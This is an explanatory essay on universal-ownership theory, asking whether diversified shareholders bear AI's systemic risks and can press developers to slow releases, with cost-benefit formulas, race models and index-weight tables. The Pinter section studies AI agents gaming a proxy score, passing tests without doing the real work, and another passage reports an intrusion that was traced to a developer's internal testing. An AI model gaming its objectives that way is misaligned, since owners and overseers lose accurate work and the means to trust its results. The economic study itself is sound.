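# Whether Diversified Shareholders Bear the Systemic Risks of AI and May Press Developers to Slow Down

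## Index ownership and the argument for cautious shareholders

Universal ownership is a theory in finance and company law about investors whose holdings are so widely spread that their returns depend more on the whole economy than on any one company. Large pension funds and sovereign wealth funds are the usual examples. Such an investor may lose overall when one company in its portfolio profits by damaging the others. Scholars developed the theory mainly for pollution and climate change, and some of its supporters now apply it to artificial intelligence. They argue that an investor that owns shares in nearly every listed company has a financial reason to want developers, the companies that build the most capable AI models, to release those models more carefully, even if that lowers the developers' profits.

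### From saver to company

When a teacher pays into a pension, the money goes to an asset owner, an institution such as a pension fund that holds money for its beneficiaries. The pension fund usually hires an asset manager, a firm that invests other people's money for a fee, to buy shares. A saver can also buy one of the manager's funds directly. Either way, there is at least one intermediary between the company and the person who bears the gain or loss, and the asset manager usually casts the votes attached to the shares.

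The most important managers here are BlackRock, Vanguard and State Street, the largest managers of index funds, which the literature calls the Big Three. They vote for millions of owners "who never see a ballot" (Hu, Bishop and Partnoy, *Mirror Voting*, 2026). Since 2022 all three have let some clients choose how to vote. Institutions with about a quarter of the eligible assets have joined BlackRock's scheme, but only roughly 40,000 of the more than one million individuals Vanguard had invited by the end of 2024 signed up. BlackRock's *Investment Stewardship Voting Spotlight* (2026) lists several parties that now vote its clients' shares, including two in-house teams and the clients in its voting-choice scheme.

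An index fund holds every company in a published list, in set proportions. Vanguard's fund tracking the S&P 500, a list of about 500 large US companies, had 503 holdings on 31 July 2026 (Vanguard, 2026). Nvidia, which makes the chips that most AI developers use, accounted for 7.55% of the fund, or about $128 billion. If the fund's managers believed that one company on the list was endangering the others, they could not sell it, because they have promised investors to match the list. They could only use stewardship, which means voting, meeting with management and making public statements.

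A pension fund has more freedom because it can take its money out of the index fund, but doing so doesn't fully protect it. Gordon (2022), in *Systematic Stewardship*, points out that an investor can only leave an investment by selling it to someone else, so the company carries on under a new owner. If the company's conduct then harms the wider economy, the seller still bears the losses on its other holdings.

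Published figures for the Big Three's holdings differ. *Say on Pay* (Illian, 2026) puts them at 15–16% of the S&P 500, and *Activist investors are losing the Big Three* (Goswami, 2025) puts them at roughly 20% of the US stock market. Hu and colleagues give more than 25% of the shares of most S&P 500 companies. They rely on 2019 work by the legal scholars Lucian Bebchuk and Scott Hirst, but Harvard Magazine's *Index funds defer to corporate management* reports Bebchuk's 25% as a share of the votes cast. The safer estimate for shares held is 15–20%.

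The three managers' share of the votes is higher than their share of the stock because many other shareholders never vote. Illian cites estimates that 71% of retail shareholders and 9% of institutions do not vote. In 2021 BlackRock and Vanguard held about 12% of the shares and cast more than 20% of the votes. If the same ratio applied to all three managers, their 15–16% holding would carry about a quarter of the votes, enough to decide a close contest but not to win one alone.

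### Costs that come back to the owner

An externality is a cost or benefit of a company's activity that falls on others. If a factory pollutes a river and a brewery downstream has to pay to clean its water, the factory's owner can ignore that cost unless they also own the brewery.

Most of what happens at a single company matters little to an investor who owns them all. In Gordon's example, if Burger King improves its operations, it will probably take customers from McDonald's, and a fund that holds both ends up about where it started. But market-wide risk, which finance texts call "systematic risk", hits most holdings at once, so diversification does not remove it. A financial crisis is the standard example. Lukomnik and Hawley, in *MPT Paradox*, say that this risk determines 75–94% of an investor's return. The figure explains why a diversified investor might care about the whole market's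 health, but it is not evidence that the investor can do anything about it.

### From pension funds to AI

Robert Monks and Nell Minow introduced the idea of universal owners to the debate on corporate governance in their 1996 book *Watching the Watchers*. In a passage that Gordon quotes, they observed that a pension fund can concern itself with pollution, vocational education and retraining, while an owner of one company would see only expenses that its competitors avoid. James Hawley and Andrew Williams developed the idea in 2000. They wrote that a universal owner in effect owns a representative sample of the economy, and so loses from the economy's inefficiencies and gains when the economy improves.

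Condon's *Externalities and the Common Owner* (2021) estimates whether BlackRock would gain by forcing Chevron and Exxon each to cut emissions by 40%. It assumes that each company's shares would fall by 20%, so BlackRock would lose $6.3 billion on the two stakes. Condon then ran DICE, William Nordhaus's model of climate and the economy, once with emissions on their usual path and once with 1% of industrial emissions removed every year until 2100. Over 100 years, at a discount rate of 7%, the lower emissions reduced the damage to BlackRock's portfolio by $9.7 billion. On these estimates, BlackRock should intervene, because the damage avoided exceeds the loss on the two stakes.

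Condon calls the calculation an oversimplification, and its known faults bias it in opposite directions. Marcel Kahan and Edward Rock objected that other oil producers, including state-owned ones, could pump what Exxon did not, leaving BlackRock with the loss and little benefit. In a 2025 lecture that the European Corporate Governance Institute (ECGI) reviewed, Condon argued that DICE badly understates catastrophic damage. Kahan and Rock's objection applies directly to AI, because a developer that slows down also has rivals ready to take its place.

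Gordon's argument is narrower than Condon's. Condon compares expected gains with expected losses, whereas Gordon starts from the premise that investors will give up some return to carry less risk. Gordon argues that if activist shareholders push a very large bank to take bigger risks, an index fund should side with the bank's cautious managers, because the bank's collapse would hurt every other holding. Gordon is also wary of more ambitious claims about universal owners, because savers have interests apart from their portfolios, the wealthy own most shares, much of the economy is in private hands, and governments will not surrender their power to asset managers.

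Jon Lukomnik and Hawley's 2021 book, *Moving Beyond Modern Portfolio Theory*, describes investors who try to reduce risk across the whole market. Gosling (2024), in *Universal Owners and Climate Change*, reports that their examples of systemic risks already included artificial intelligence, alongside climate change, deforestation, drug-resistant microbes, gender diversity and mining safety. The corresponding entry in their own summary for Proxy Preview, *A New Investment Theory for Dealing with Systemic Risks*, is "the governance of technology". Such a varied list can lead people to suspect that almost any cause qualifies, a suspicion Gosling notes on the political right, so each risk needs its own explanation of how it would harm a portfolio.

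Writers also disagree about who counts as a universal owner. Quigley (2019), in *Universal Ownership in the Anthropocene*, reserves the term for asset owners and calls the big index-fund firms "universal managers", whose incentives, in her view, conflict with their clients' interests. Irvin (2022), in *Universal Owners, Shareholder Primacy, and Stakeholderism*, treats the largest index funds as a type of universal owner, but one that fits the term less well than public pension funds do.

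### A financial argument, not an ethical one

Supporters of universal ownership favor restraint at one company only where it leaves the investor's whole portfolio better off. Gosling explains that they keep to this condition because, in most countries, people who invest for others may not give up returns for a social goal unless their clients have told them to. An ethical investor, by contrast, might accept a lower return in order to do less harm. Economists such as Oliver Hart and Luigi Zingales defend a related position, that companies should serve whatever their shareholders value, money or otherwise.

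Irvin also distinguishes universal owners from ordinary ESG investors, who consider environmental, social and governance matters when they judge a company. An ESG investor worries that an externality will eventually hurt the company that caused it, through regulation or a damaged reputation. A universal owner already bears the cost through the other companies in its portfolio. So a shareholder who warns a developer that careless releases will end in lawsuits is making an ESG argument, which any investor in that company could make, diversified or not.

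An argument based only on financial returns leaves out harm to people who own no shares and matter little to the companies in the portfolio. Gosling cites work by Roberto Tallarita showing that India, Africa, the Middle East and Latin America have over half the world's people but supply 8% of the revenues behind BlackRock's 30 largest exchange-traded funds (funds whose own shares trade on an exchange). In her lecture, Condon put BlackRock's financial exposure to climate losses at about $8.2 billion and said the damage to society from its investments could exceed $900 billion. On those figures, an investor who considered only financial losses would respond to less than a hundredth of the harm.

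### The argument about AI, link by link

Friedman (2026), in *How Many AI Regulators Has the Pope?*, applies the argument for cautious shareholders to AI. A technology company may find extra risk worth taking if it gains an edge over competitors, but he writes that institutions invested across the whole economy would suffer losses throughout their portfolios from a single calamitous failure. Friedman, a co-founder of the company Novata, wants sovereign funds, public pension funds and endowments to make access to their capital depend on standards such as independent safety audits. He says that these institutions manage more than $75 trillion, around 70% of world GDP, and own a majority of the world economy. The 70% figure does not show that they own a majority, because it compares a stock of assets with a single year's output.

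Laid out in full, the argument has five links:

1. A developer that hurries a model out imposes costs on others.
2. Those costs fall to a large extent on companies that the investor also owns.
3. The investor's part of the costs exceeds its part of what the hurry earns.
4. The investor can change what the developer does.
5. The law allows the investor to try.

Recent evidence shows that AI developers can harm others. In July 2026 Fortune (2026) reported on an intrusion at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Hugging Face had contained the intrusion and gone to the police days before OpenAI traced the activity to its own internal testing. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the incident forced the company to pause its model training, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). Some of OpenAI's researchers fear much worse,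 and one compared the coming growth in AI capability to a runaway nuclear chain reaction. Because the intrusion came from testing rather than a release, it supports a claim about hurried development in general. It harmed one company, and whether such harms add up to systemic AI risk, meaning damage to the economy as a whole, depends on which ones spread and how far.

The comparison of costs and gains can be written down. Say the investor owns a fraction *s* of the developer and a fraction *m* of every other listed company. More caution lowers the developer's value by *C* and raises the value of the others by *D*, compared with a hurried release. The investor comes out ahead if

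*mD* > *sC*.

A fund that tracks the whole market owns about the same fraction of every company, so *m* and *s* cancel and the condition becomes *D* > *C*. The fund's size therefore doesn't affect whether it benefits from caution, but it does affect whether pressing for caution is worth the expense. If pressure works with probability *p* and costs the fund *k*, the effort is worthwhile only when *p*(*mD* − *sC*) > *k*.

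*D* is a net figure because delay spares other companies some damage but also postpones their gains from using the new model and hurts suppliers who profit from the race. If slower releases cut Nvidia's share price by a fifth, Vanguard's fund would lose about 1.5% of its value, and its other holdings would together have to be worth about 1.6% more than they otherwise would be to offset the loss. Some of those holdings are also companies that gain from fast AI development, so the rest would have to rise by more than 1.6%.

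A developer's conduct is harder to change during a release race, in which each company shortens its testing or weakens safeguards for fear of falling behind. Experts told Fortune that no company can credibly slow down alone, because less cautious rivals would gain ground. Altman has said that "we may have to pace the rate of AI development". A shareholder in several rivals could in principle press them all at once, though a founder controls the vote at some developers, and others have no publicly traded shares. Gosling sees no legal difficulty in an investor aiming for portfolio returns, but directors generally may not harm their own company's long-term prospects to benefit their shareholders' other holdings.

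### Gosling's two tests

Gosling's article supplies a standard for judging arguments of this kind. Universal ownership can justify action on an issue, Gosling proposes, only if it passes both of these tests:

- There is a credible path, resting on evidence, from reducing the risk to better risk-adjusted returns (returns after allowing for the risk taken to earn them) on the whole portfolio.
- There is evidence that investors have the tools to reduce the risk without exposing their clients to excessive costs and risks.

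For AI, the returns test covers the claims about who bears the costs of rushed development and whether those costs outweigh the gains. The test of tools covers the claim that shareholders can change a developer's conduct. Legal permission is a separate condition, and an argument that fails either test would still fail even if the law allowed shareholders to act.

The tests are demanding. Gosling applied them to the most common climate goal among investors, holding warming to 1.5°C, and found that investors could reasonably doubt that reaching it would maximise their returns. Research also showed that their influence over the outcome was extremely limited. Gosling still concluded that investors could in good faith pursue more modest climate goals, such as pressing companies to make their lobbying match their public promises, because runaway warming would be so destructive.

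Gosling's tests come from an earlier framework with a third criterion, comparative advantage. Gosling's article leaves it aside, but it seems worth keeping for AI. Rose (2024), in *A Hard Look at Portfolio-Focused Stewardship*, asks what other tools diversified investors have against harm that one of their holdings does to another. Goshen and Hamdani (2023), in *Will Systematic Stewardship Save the Planet?*, conclude that shareholder pressure is a very poor substitute for environmental regulation. They think universal owners would do better to lobby politicians, which these investors already do well.

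Much also depends on what the investor asks for. Halting all training for a year would cost developers and their suppliers a great deal, and would achieve little unless every serious competitor joined in. Publishing safety tests before each release would cost a developer far less, so it would need to prevent far less damage to pass the returns test, and a company might agree to it without waiting for its rivals.

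## How a common owner weighs a race between AI developers

A common owner is an investor that holds shares in competing companies. When one AI developer wins customers from another, a fund that owns both comes out about even, as in Gordon's example of Burger King and McDonald's. The condition *D* > *C* treats the developer's gain from speed as a single sum, so a common owner has to separate out the part won from other companies it owns.

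### New value and value taken from rivals

Suppose a developer can release a model now or test it for another six months. Releasing now earns it new value, *N*, from business that no company would otherwise have had, and a transfer, *T*, from customers who would otherwise have paid a rival. It also adds a probability *p* of an accident that would cost other listed companies *L*, which raises their expected loss by *pL*.

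A shareholder who owns nothing but the developer counts *N* + *T* and stops there. An investor in the whole market owns the same small fraction *s* of the developer and of the companies that the accident would hurt, but it may own only some of the rivals. Let *h* be the fraction of the rivals' value that it holds, on a scale where 1 means that it owns as much of every rival as it does of other companies, and 0 means that it owns none of them. An early release then changes the value of its portfolio by

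*s*(*N* + *T*) − *shT* − *spL*.

As before, the size of the stake cancels, and the investor favours release only if

*N* + (1 − *h*)*T* > *pL*.

In the earlier notation, *C* is *N* + *T* and *D* is *pL* + *hT*.

An example with invented figures shows how much depends on *h*. Suppose *N* is $10 billion, *T* is $30 billion, *p* is 1% and *L* is $2 trillion. The expected loss is then $20 billion.

| Investor | *h* | Gain counted ($bn) | Expected loss counted ($bn) | Net effect of release ($bn) |
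|---|---|---|---|---|
| Owns the developer alone | 0 | 40 | 0 | +40 |
| Owns the market but no rival | 0 | 40 | 20 | +20 |
| Owns the market and half of the rivals' value | 1/2 | 25 | 20 | +5 |
| Owns the market and two thirds of the rivals' value | 2/3 | 20 | 20 | 0 |
| Owns the market and every rival | 1 | 10 | 20 | −10 |

These sums are for the whole market, and each diversified investor bears a fraction of them. A fund that owns 5% of every company would lose $500 million in the case shown in the last row. The sums change sign at *h* = 2/3.

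On the same figures, the owner of every rival favours release only if *p* is below 0.5%, while the market investor with no stake in the rivals would accept a risk of up to 2%. If *p* is between those thresholds, investors who agree about the danger will disagree about the release because of what else they own. The thresholds differ only by a factor of four, and nobody can estimate the chance of an AI accident that precisely, so an honest analyst could support or oppose release in a case like this one.

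The formula treats a 1% chance of losing $2 trillion as equal to a certain loss of $20 billion. Most savers would pay extra to avoid the gamble, so the formula is too favourable to release. It also omits the gains to customers and suppliers in the portfolio, which must be subtracted from *pL* as they were from *D*. The developer may also gain less than its rivals lose. If an early release starts a price war, the difference goes to customers, some of whom the fund also owns. And *p* covers only the risk that hurrying adds, so a model that would be just as dangerous after six more months of testing has a *p* of zero, however great the danger.

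### Rivals outside the portfolio

For AI, *h* is probably not close to 1, although arguments about universal owners tend to assume that it is. An index fund cannot buy shares in an unlisted laboratory, although it may hold part of one indirectly through a listed investor. It also cannot buy the shares a founder keeps, so if a founder keeps 40% of a company, outside investors can own at most 60%. For a foreign fund, a Chinese developer that sells no shares abroad is effectively unlisted.

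The relevant *h* is an average weighted by the share of the transfer that comes from each rival. Suppose half of the $30 billion would come from listed rivals with widely spread shares, a quarter from a listed rival whose founder owns 40%, and a quarter from an unlisted laboratory. Then *h* is 0.5 + 0.25 × 0.6 + 0, or 0.65, and the owner now favours release by half a billion dollars. The familiar argument that American developers must not fall behind Chinese ones therefore also applies to portfolios, because business won from a company that the fund cannot own is a real gain to the fund.

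If the hurrying developer is unlisted, the fund gets none of the $40 billion. It still loses $30 billion on the listed rivals and faces the expected loss of $20 billion, so it has five times as much reason to want restraint as in the last row of the table. But it has no shares in that developer to vote.

Kahan and Rock's objection about oil, that somebody else will pump what Exxon does not, fits the same arithmetic. Suppose that if the developer waits, there is an even chance that a rival releases a similar model, earns the same *N* and *T* (this time at the first developer's expense) and creates the same risk. The owner's preference then flips at *h* = 0.9 instead of *h* = 2/3, and even an owner of every rival gains $5 billion from restraint, half as much as before. If the rival is certain to release, waiting does not reduce the risk. The owner of everything then has no preference about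 who goes first, and any investor with less than a full stake in the rivals prefers that the developer it owns does.

In that last case *pL* is the same on both sides and cancels, so a bigger disaster would not change anyone's decision. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) derives a similar result for competitors choosing when to deploy a dangerous system. The loss from the catastrophe enters every player's payoff but drops out of the condition that determines when they deploy, so it deters nobody, whatever its size. Under those assumptions, a campaign that only persuades investors that the danger is enormous would fail. Investors would also need reason to think that restraint at one developer reduces the total risk.

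### How much weight a manager gives to rivals

The formula describes what an owner would like. Managers decide, and they answer to many shareholders with different portfolios. Economists have a standard way to combine those interests, which Salop and O'Brien (2000), in *Competitive Effects of Partial Ownership*, built into a general framework for judging partial stakes in competing companies. The manager maximises the company's own profit plus a weight, *λ*, times the rival's profit. For each shareholder *i*, write *aᵢ* for its fraction of the company, *bᵢ* for its fraction of the rival, and *γᵢ* for its control over the company's manager. Then

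*λ* = Σ *γᵢbᵢ* / Σ *γᵢaᵢ*.

If *λ* is 0, the manager ignores the rival's profit. If it is 1, the manager values a dollar of the rival's profit as much as a dollar of the company's own, as though the two had merged.

In a simple case, a fund owns 15% of a developer and 15% of its rival, and a founder owns 40% of the developer alone. If control follows shareholdings and every other shareholder is too small to matter, the weight *λ* is 0.15² / (0.15² + 0.40²), or about 0.12. In the worked example, assuming that the fund also owns 15% of every other listed company, the manager counts the $40 billion gain in full but only 12% of the $50 billion that other companies lose, and so sees a net gain of about $34 billion. The manager would hold back only if *λ* exceeded 0.8. The fund clearly wants caution, but its preference has little effect on the decision of a manager who weighs all shareholders'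 interests as the model prescribes.

Without the founder, the same formula gives *λ* = 1, which means that a fund with 15% has complete control because the remaining shareholders are scattered. Critics consider this a defect, since a manager would surely not ignore the owners of the other 85%. If a founder holds a majority of the votes, it seems more natural to set the fund's control at zero, which makes *λ* zero too. The result therefore depends heavily on the assumption about control. *The Competitive Effects of Common Ownership* (O'Brien, 2019) describes the question of how ownership turns into control as unsettled, and discusses further complications when common owners hold shares in many industries, as index funds do. Economists also dispute whether managers behave this way in practice.

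Competition economists developed these weights out of concern for consumers, because a manager who cares about a rival's profit has less reason to cut prices. The hope for AI safety is that a common owner would soften competition over speed in the same way.

### Enmity and the race to the precipice

The best-known model of an AI race contains something very like *h*. In *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), *n* teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a random capability between 0 and *µ* and chooses a level of safety, *s*, between 0 and 1 (this *s* is unrelated to the size of a stake). The team with the highest capability minus safety wins. It then succeeds with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster. Each team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* is the "enmity" between teams.

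An investor that holds a fraction *h* of the rival's value gets *h* when the rival succeeds. Its enmity is therefore 1 − *h*.

When no team knows anyone's capability, including its own, the balance works out as follows. If a team cuts its safety by a small amount *ε*, its chance of winning rises by *ε*/*µ*. Winning in place of a rival is worth *se*, so the expected gain is *εse*/*µ*. Against that, the team would have won anyway with probability 1/*n*, and in those cases it has added *ε* to the chance of disaster, at an expected cost of *ε*/*n*. Gain and cost are equal when

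*s* = *µ*/(*en*).

The probability of disaster is then 1 − *µ*/(*en*), or zero once *µ* is at least as large as *en*.

With five teams and *µ* = 1, full enmity gives an 80% chance of disaster. Enmity of one half, as if each team's owner held half of its rivals' value, lowers the chance to 60%, and enmity of one fifth lowers it to zero. These large reductions require every team to act exactly as such an owner would wish. If the teams instead gave their rivals the weight of 0.12 from the founder example, enmity would be 0.88 and the chance of disaster about 77%, barely lower than with no common ownership.

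Enmity could also be low for reasons unrelated to shareholders. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021), which builds on the same model, points out that firms may prefer a rival's victory to a disaster because they depend on the wider economy, or because coming first is worth little.

Fewer teams also means less danger in most versions of the model, but the danger rises when teams know each other's capabilities. With five teams, *µ* = 1 and enmity of one half, this knowledge raises the chance of disaster from 60% to 67%, because a leader that sees a rival close behind knows it has to take risks. If the model is right, investors who ask developers to publish more about their systems may be increasing the danger.

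### Slowing one developer or slowing them all

Later models let firms choose their speed. In *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026), firms divide limited resources between reaching artificial general intelligence (AGI) first and making it safe. When the same resources are spread over more firms, a larger share goes into speed and the danger rises. Above a critical market size, firms keep racing even though reaching AGI has a negative expected value for them. Dziuda explained to UChicago Harris (2026) that firms do this because a catastrophe hurts them whether or not they compete, so they may as well compete and hope to win.

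In that situation, the argument from diversification adds less than one might expect. Even a shareholder who owns only one of the racing developers loses from the race and would welcome a rule that slowed them all. Diversified owners might help bring about such a rule, since the same investors can speak to several of the competitors.

Researchers disagree about whether persuading one developer to slow down would be enough. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues are fairly hopeful that if one company can convincingly commit to moving more slowly and spending more on safety, its competitors will slow down too. Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, finds much less benefit. In Gan's model, three laboratories each choose how much of their computing power to put into making AI more capable. Arriving earlier improves a laboratory's odds of winning a commercial prize, and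 a catastrophe at any one of them wipes out the value of all three.

In the baseline, the three racing laboratories put half of their computing power into this research and pass through the dangerous period in 18 months, with a 75% chance of catastrophe. If all three instead adopt the single research share that maximises their combined payoff, the period lengthens to 69 months and the chance falls to 6%. An investor that owned all three laboratories and nothing else would choose roughly this share. If only one laboratory adopts the slower pace, the others reduce their research share from 50% to 35%, and the chance of catastrophe falls to 57%, about 27% of the improvement achieved when all three slow down. But when the prize is small compared with what a laboratory is worth without it, rivals respond to a little restraint by speeding up.

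Gan also separates the two motives that a common owner would want to remove. A racing laboratory will accept another month's delay only if it lowers cumulative hazard (the monthly risks added up) by 0.083, compared with 0.0025 under the common rule. The contest for the prize, which resembles *T*, accounts for 0.075 of the 0.083. The laboratory's indifference to the risk it creates for its competitors, which resembles *pL*, adds 0.005, and ordinary impatience adds the rest. But the two motives reinforce each other. The chance of catastrophe would be 12% if only the contest were removed, and 33% if only the indifference were removed.

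These figures are illustrative. The 75% comes from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and Gan chose the strength of the contest so that the model would produce fast racing. When Gan starts from a 25% chance of catastrophe instead, the common rule lowers it to 3.8%, and the ignored hazard matters more, on average, than the contest. The comparison also leaves out losses beyond the laboratories, which would make an owner of the whole market more cautious than Gan's benchmark, and AI's benefits to customers, which would make that owner less cautious.

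Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, show that profit-seeking firms can sometimes restrain themselves without a common owner. In their model, two firms continuously adjust their speed while observing each other's progress. Risk arises when the leading firm's capability exceeds a steadily rising safety threshold. Both firms race if the hazard is low. If it is high, racing is no longer stable, and each firm holds back near the threshold because a disaster would end its own profits. At intermediate levels, either pattern can persist. A greater hazard deters racing here, unlike in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, because a firm can lower the risk it faces by pausing. Fudenberg and Koh add that firms would hold back under a wider range of conditions if they counted some of society's losses. A diversified shareholder would want them to do so, at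 least for losses to its other holdings.

The middle range looks most promising for investors. Both firms could be racing only because each expects the other to, and a large shareholder in both might help change those expectations without asking either to sacrifice profit. A firm that has fallen behind may be the hardest to persuade. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) describes a game in which people chose the unsafe option more readily when they were behind and also reacted to their opponent's earlier choices.

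Fudenberg and Koh also reach the opposite conclusion from Armstrong and colleagues about openness. They find that restraint is harder to sustain when firms can hide their progress for a while, because a firm that cheats can build a lead before the other responds. The conclusions differ because the teams in *Racing to the Precipice* choose their safety once, so they can use information about each other only to decide how much risk to run. Firms in Fudenberg and Koh's model can respond to each other's moves and use that information to catch cheating. Real developers release models repeatedly and watch one another closely, so Fudenberg and Koh's model is the better guide for an investor deciding whether to ask for disclosure.

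### Pinter's model of a shared risk

Most of a universal owner's portfolio consists of companies that use AI rather than develop it, and these companies may also take too much risk. In *AI Misalignment and the Limits of Market Discipline* (2026), Gabor Pinter, an economist at the Bank for International Settlements, models such companies to examine whether they install too much AI capacity.

Each firm in the model installs some capacity and hands it to an AI agent. The agent's objective gives weight to both the firm's profit and a "proxy score", which measures apparent success, such as passing a test without doing the job the test was meant to check. The agent therefore uses some capacity for useful work and diverts the rest to raising the score. The owner knows this but cannot prevent it. The more capacity agents divert across the economy, the more likely a common loss becomes, which destroys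 part of every firm's output.

Market prices restrain the agents to some extent. When they all divert capacity, firms need fewer workers and wages fall. Cheaper labour makes the remaining useful AI work more profitable at the margin, so the agents return some capacity to it. The shared risk has the opposite effect. A common loss would reduce profits but not the proxy score, so as the loss becomes more likely, useful work is worth less to the agents and they divert more capacity. If this feedback is strong enough, the economy can settle in either a good state with little diversion or a bad one with a lot.

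Pinter then lets owners decide how much capacity to buy. Each one anticipates what its own agent will do, but takes wages and the chance of a common loss as given, because one firm is too small to change either. When all the firms expand together, three effects appear that no single owner has allowed for:

- Wages rise, which makes useful AI work less profitable and leads agents to divert more of the new capacity.
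- The common loss becomes likelier, which encourages still more diversion.
- People face a greater chance of losing part of their income.

All three lower welfare if agents divert some capacity and the feedback is not so strong that diversion feeds on itself. A small coordinated cut in capacity therefore makes people better off. In Pinter's numerical example, each firm installs 1 unit of capacity, but the best amount would be about 0.86.

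The households in this model are diversified because they own all the firms. The firms still buy too much capacity, because each one invests based on its own return and treats the common risk as if only other firms caused it. Diversified ownership therefore does not by itself make firms cautious, and someone has to act on the shareholders' common interest.

With two sectors, the result can reverse. In Pinter's example, a final product combines software with consumer devices. If device makers install more AI and produce more devices, software becomes relatively scarce and its price rises. Useful work then becomes more rewarding for the software firms' agents, so they divert less capacity. In one numerical case, agents divert about 61% of capacity in one sector and 0.25% in the other. Cutting capacity slightly in the first sector raises welfare, and so does expanding it in the second. Pinter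 tried 27 combinations of the agents' reward weights, and a small expansion of the sector with less diversion raised welfare in 25 of them. It reduced total diversion in only 14, so some of the benefit came from higher production despite greater risk.

The reversal disappears when buyers can switch easily enough between the two goods, and in all 27 cases a small charge on AI capacity in both sectors still raised welfare. But the reversal means that an investor who asked every company in its portfolio to slow down by the same amount could be asking some that it shouldn't.

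Pinter asked four AI models for plausible values and collected twelve sets of answers for the one-sector economy. With the central values, agents divert between 1% and 6.6% of capacity, and the chance of a common loss over a year is between 0.1% and 1.3%. Feedback from shared risk adds at most 0.13 percentage points to diversion, so there is little amplification and no bad state alongside the good one. The direct risk remains, and combining each answer's probability with its damage estimate gives an expected loss of roughly 0.01% to 0.24% of income. But among the 36 scenarios that the models supplied, two pessimistic ones imply chances of a common loss of about 68% and 83%. Opinions from AI models are weak evidence for any of these numbers, and Pinter calls the exercise exploratory.

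A universal owner's interests differ from those of Pinter's social planner, the imaginary decision-maker who chooses capacity for everyone's benefit. The planner counts wages as well as profits. In Pinter's main examples workers receive 40% of output, so an owner of every firm would pay for all of the AI capacity but collect only the other 60%. It might well want to cut capacity more than the planner would, and workers would bear part of the cost. Pinter finds a related conflict in a version of the model where one controller directs the AI agents of many firms. The controller takes more account of the shared risk, which favours useful work, but it also benefits when diversion lowers its firms' wage bill, so concentrating control can reduce or worsen diversion.

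The planner can also change capacity at every firm at once. A fund that owns 15% of each firm has to persuade the boards one by one, and competition law may limit how far it can ask rivals to coordinate.

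## Which harms from AI reduce a diversified portfolio's value

A share is a claim on a company's future profits, so a harm from AI can lower the share's price in two ways. Investors may expect lower profits, or they may demand a higher return because the profits have become riskier. Only harms that work in one of these ways pass Gosling's returns test. Many serious harms do not, and some raise profits.

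| Harm | Companies that build or supply AI | Other listed companies | Losses outside the portfolio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cyberattacks and accidents with AI agents | Lose if customers or governments react | Lose output and pay for repairs | People whose data leaks or whose services fail |
| Collapse in AI investment | Lose heavily | Lose sales as the economy slows | Workers who lose jobs |
| Job displacement | Gain sales | Save on wages, but may lose customers | Displaced workers |
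| Political backlash | Lose heavily | Lose some of AI's benefits, avoid some of its harms | People whom AI would have helped |
| Human extinction | Become worthless | Become worthless | Everyone's life |

### Attacks and accidents

*Regulating Transformative Technologies* (Acemoglu and Lensman, 2023) gives three examples of the damage AI might do: cyberattacks that disrupt production in many sectors, mass unemployment, and disinformation that harms democracy. Only the cyberattacks clearly reduce profits. Acemoglu and Lensman point out that disinformation could be disastrous for democracy and still make money for social media platforms, which index funds own.

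A company hit by a cyberattack loses sales while its systems are down and pays for repairs. But an attack on one company has little effect on an index fund. Vanguard's S&P 500 fund held about $1.7 trillion of shares in July 2026. If a company that made up 0.1% of the fund lost half its value, the fund would lose 0.05%, or about $850 million. A 1% fall in every holding would cost it twenty times as much. Some of the attacked company's spending also goes to security firms that the fund owns shares in, which offsets part of the fund's loss.

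To noticeably reduce a diversified portfolio's value, an attack would have to stop work at many companies at once, most likely by disabling a supplier they all use. The intrusion at Hugging Face harmed one company, so it is weak evidence of a market-wide loss.

### AI's weight in the index

The possible damage to other companies has to be weighed against the fund's existing investment in AI. *What do investors believe about AI?* (Caldecott, 2026) reports that in late October 2026 seven companies (Alphabet, Amazon, Broadcom, Meta, Microsoft, Nvidia and SpaceXAI) made up about a fifth of the MSCI World, an index of companies in developed countries. The S&P 500 depends on AI even more. *The S&P 500 Increasingly Looks Like Two Stock Markets* (Bianco, 2026) counted 41 AI-related companies that together accounted for 48.68% of the index's value, though this broad count includes eight utilities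 and four makers of capital equipment.

If AI companies make up a fraction *w* of an index and more caution lowers their value by 10%, the rest of the index must rise by 10% × *w*/(1 − *w*) for an index fund to break even.

| Group of companies | Date in 2026 | Weight in the index | Rise needed in the rest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven AI companies, MSCI World | 29 October | About 20% | 2.5% |
| Technology sector, S&P 500 | 5 November | Over 35% | Over 5.4% |
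| 41 AI-related companies, S&P 500 | 11 October | 48.68% | 9.5% |

The sector figure, from CNA's *Tech set to still sway US stock market's course despite AI-driven swoon* (2026), includes technology companies that have little to do with AI but leaves out Alphabet, Amazon and Meta, which the index puts in other sectors.

As *w* rises, an index holder's interest moves closer to that of someone who owns only AI companies. The holder has more to lose from slower progress and a smaller share of the portfolio in other companies that could benefit from caution. But a 10% fall across all 41 companies would be a severe response to a safety measure. A rule that delayed releases by a few weeks, for example, might barely affect a utility that sells power to data centers. An investor with half its money in AI could also lose a great deal if an accident turned customers and governments against the technology.

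Buying foreign shares or bonds reduces the exposure less than one might expect. Morningstar's *Four charts that expose market concentration risk* reports that three chipmakers, SK hynix, Samsung and TSMC, account for 29% of the MSCI Emerging Markets index. The largest cloud and data-center companies have also borrowed so much that they make up about 4.8% of a leading index of US corporate bonds. The article's author works for Capital Group, which sells actively managed funds and so has a reason to stress the dangers of index funds, but the weights are easy to check.

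### Investment collapse and political backlash

A diversified investor can lose money because of AI without any AI system causing harm. In early November 2026, for example, the S&P 500's technology sector had its biggest one-day drop in over six years, at the end of a month-long slide. CNA reported that investors feared Democratic victories in the midterm elections would slow spending on data centers. The S&P 500 still ended that week up nearly 8% for the year.

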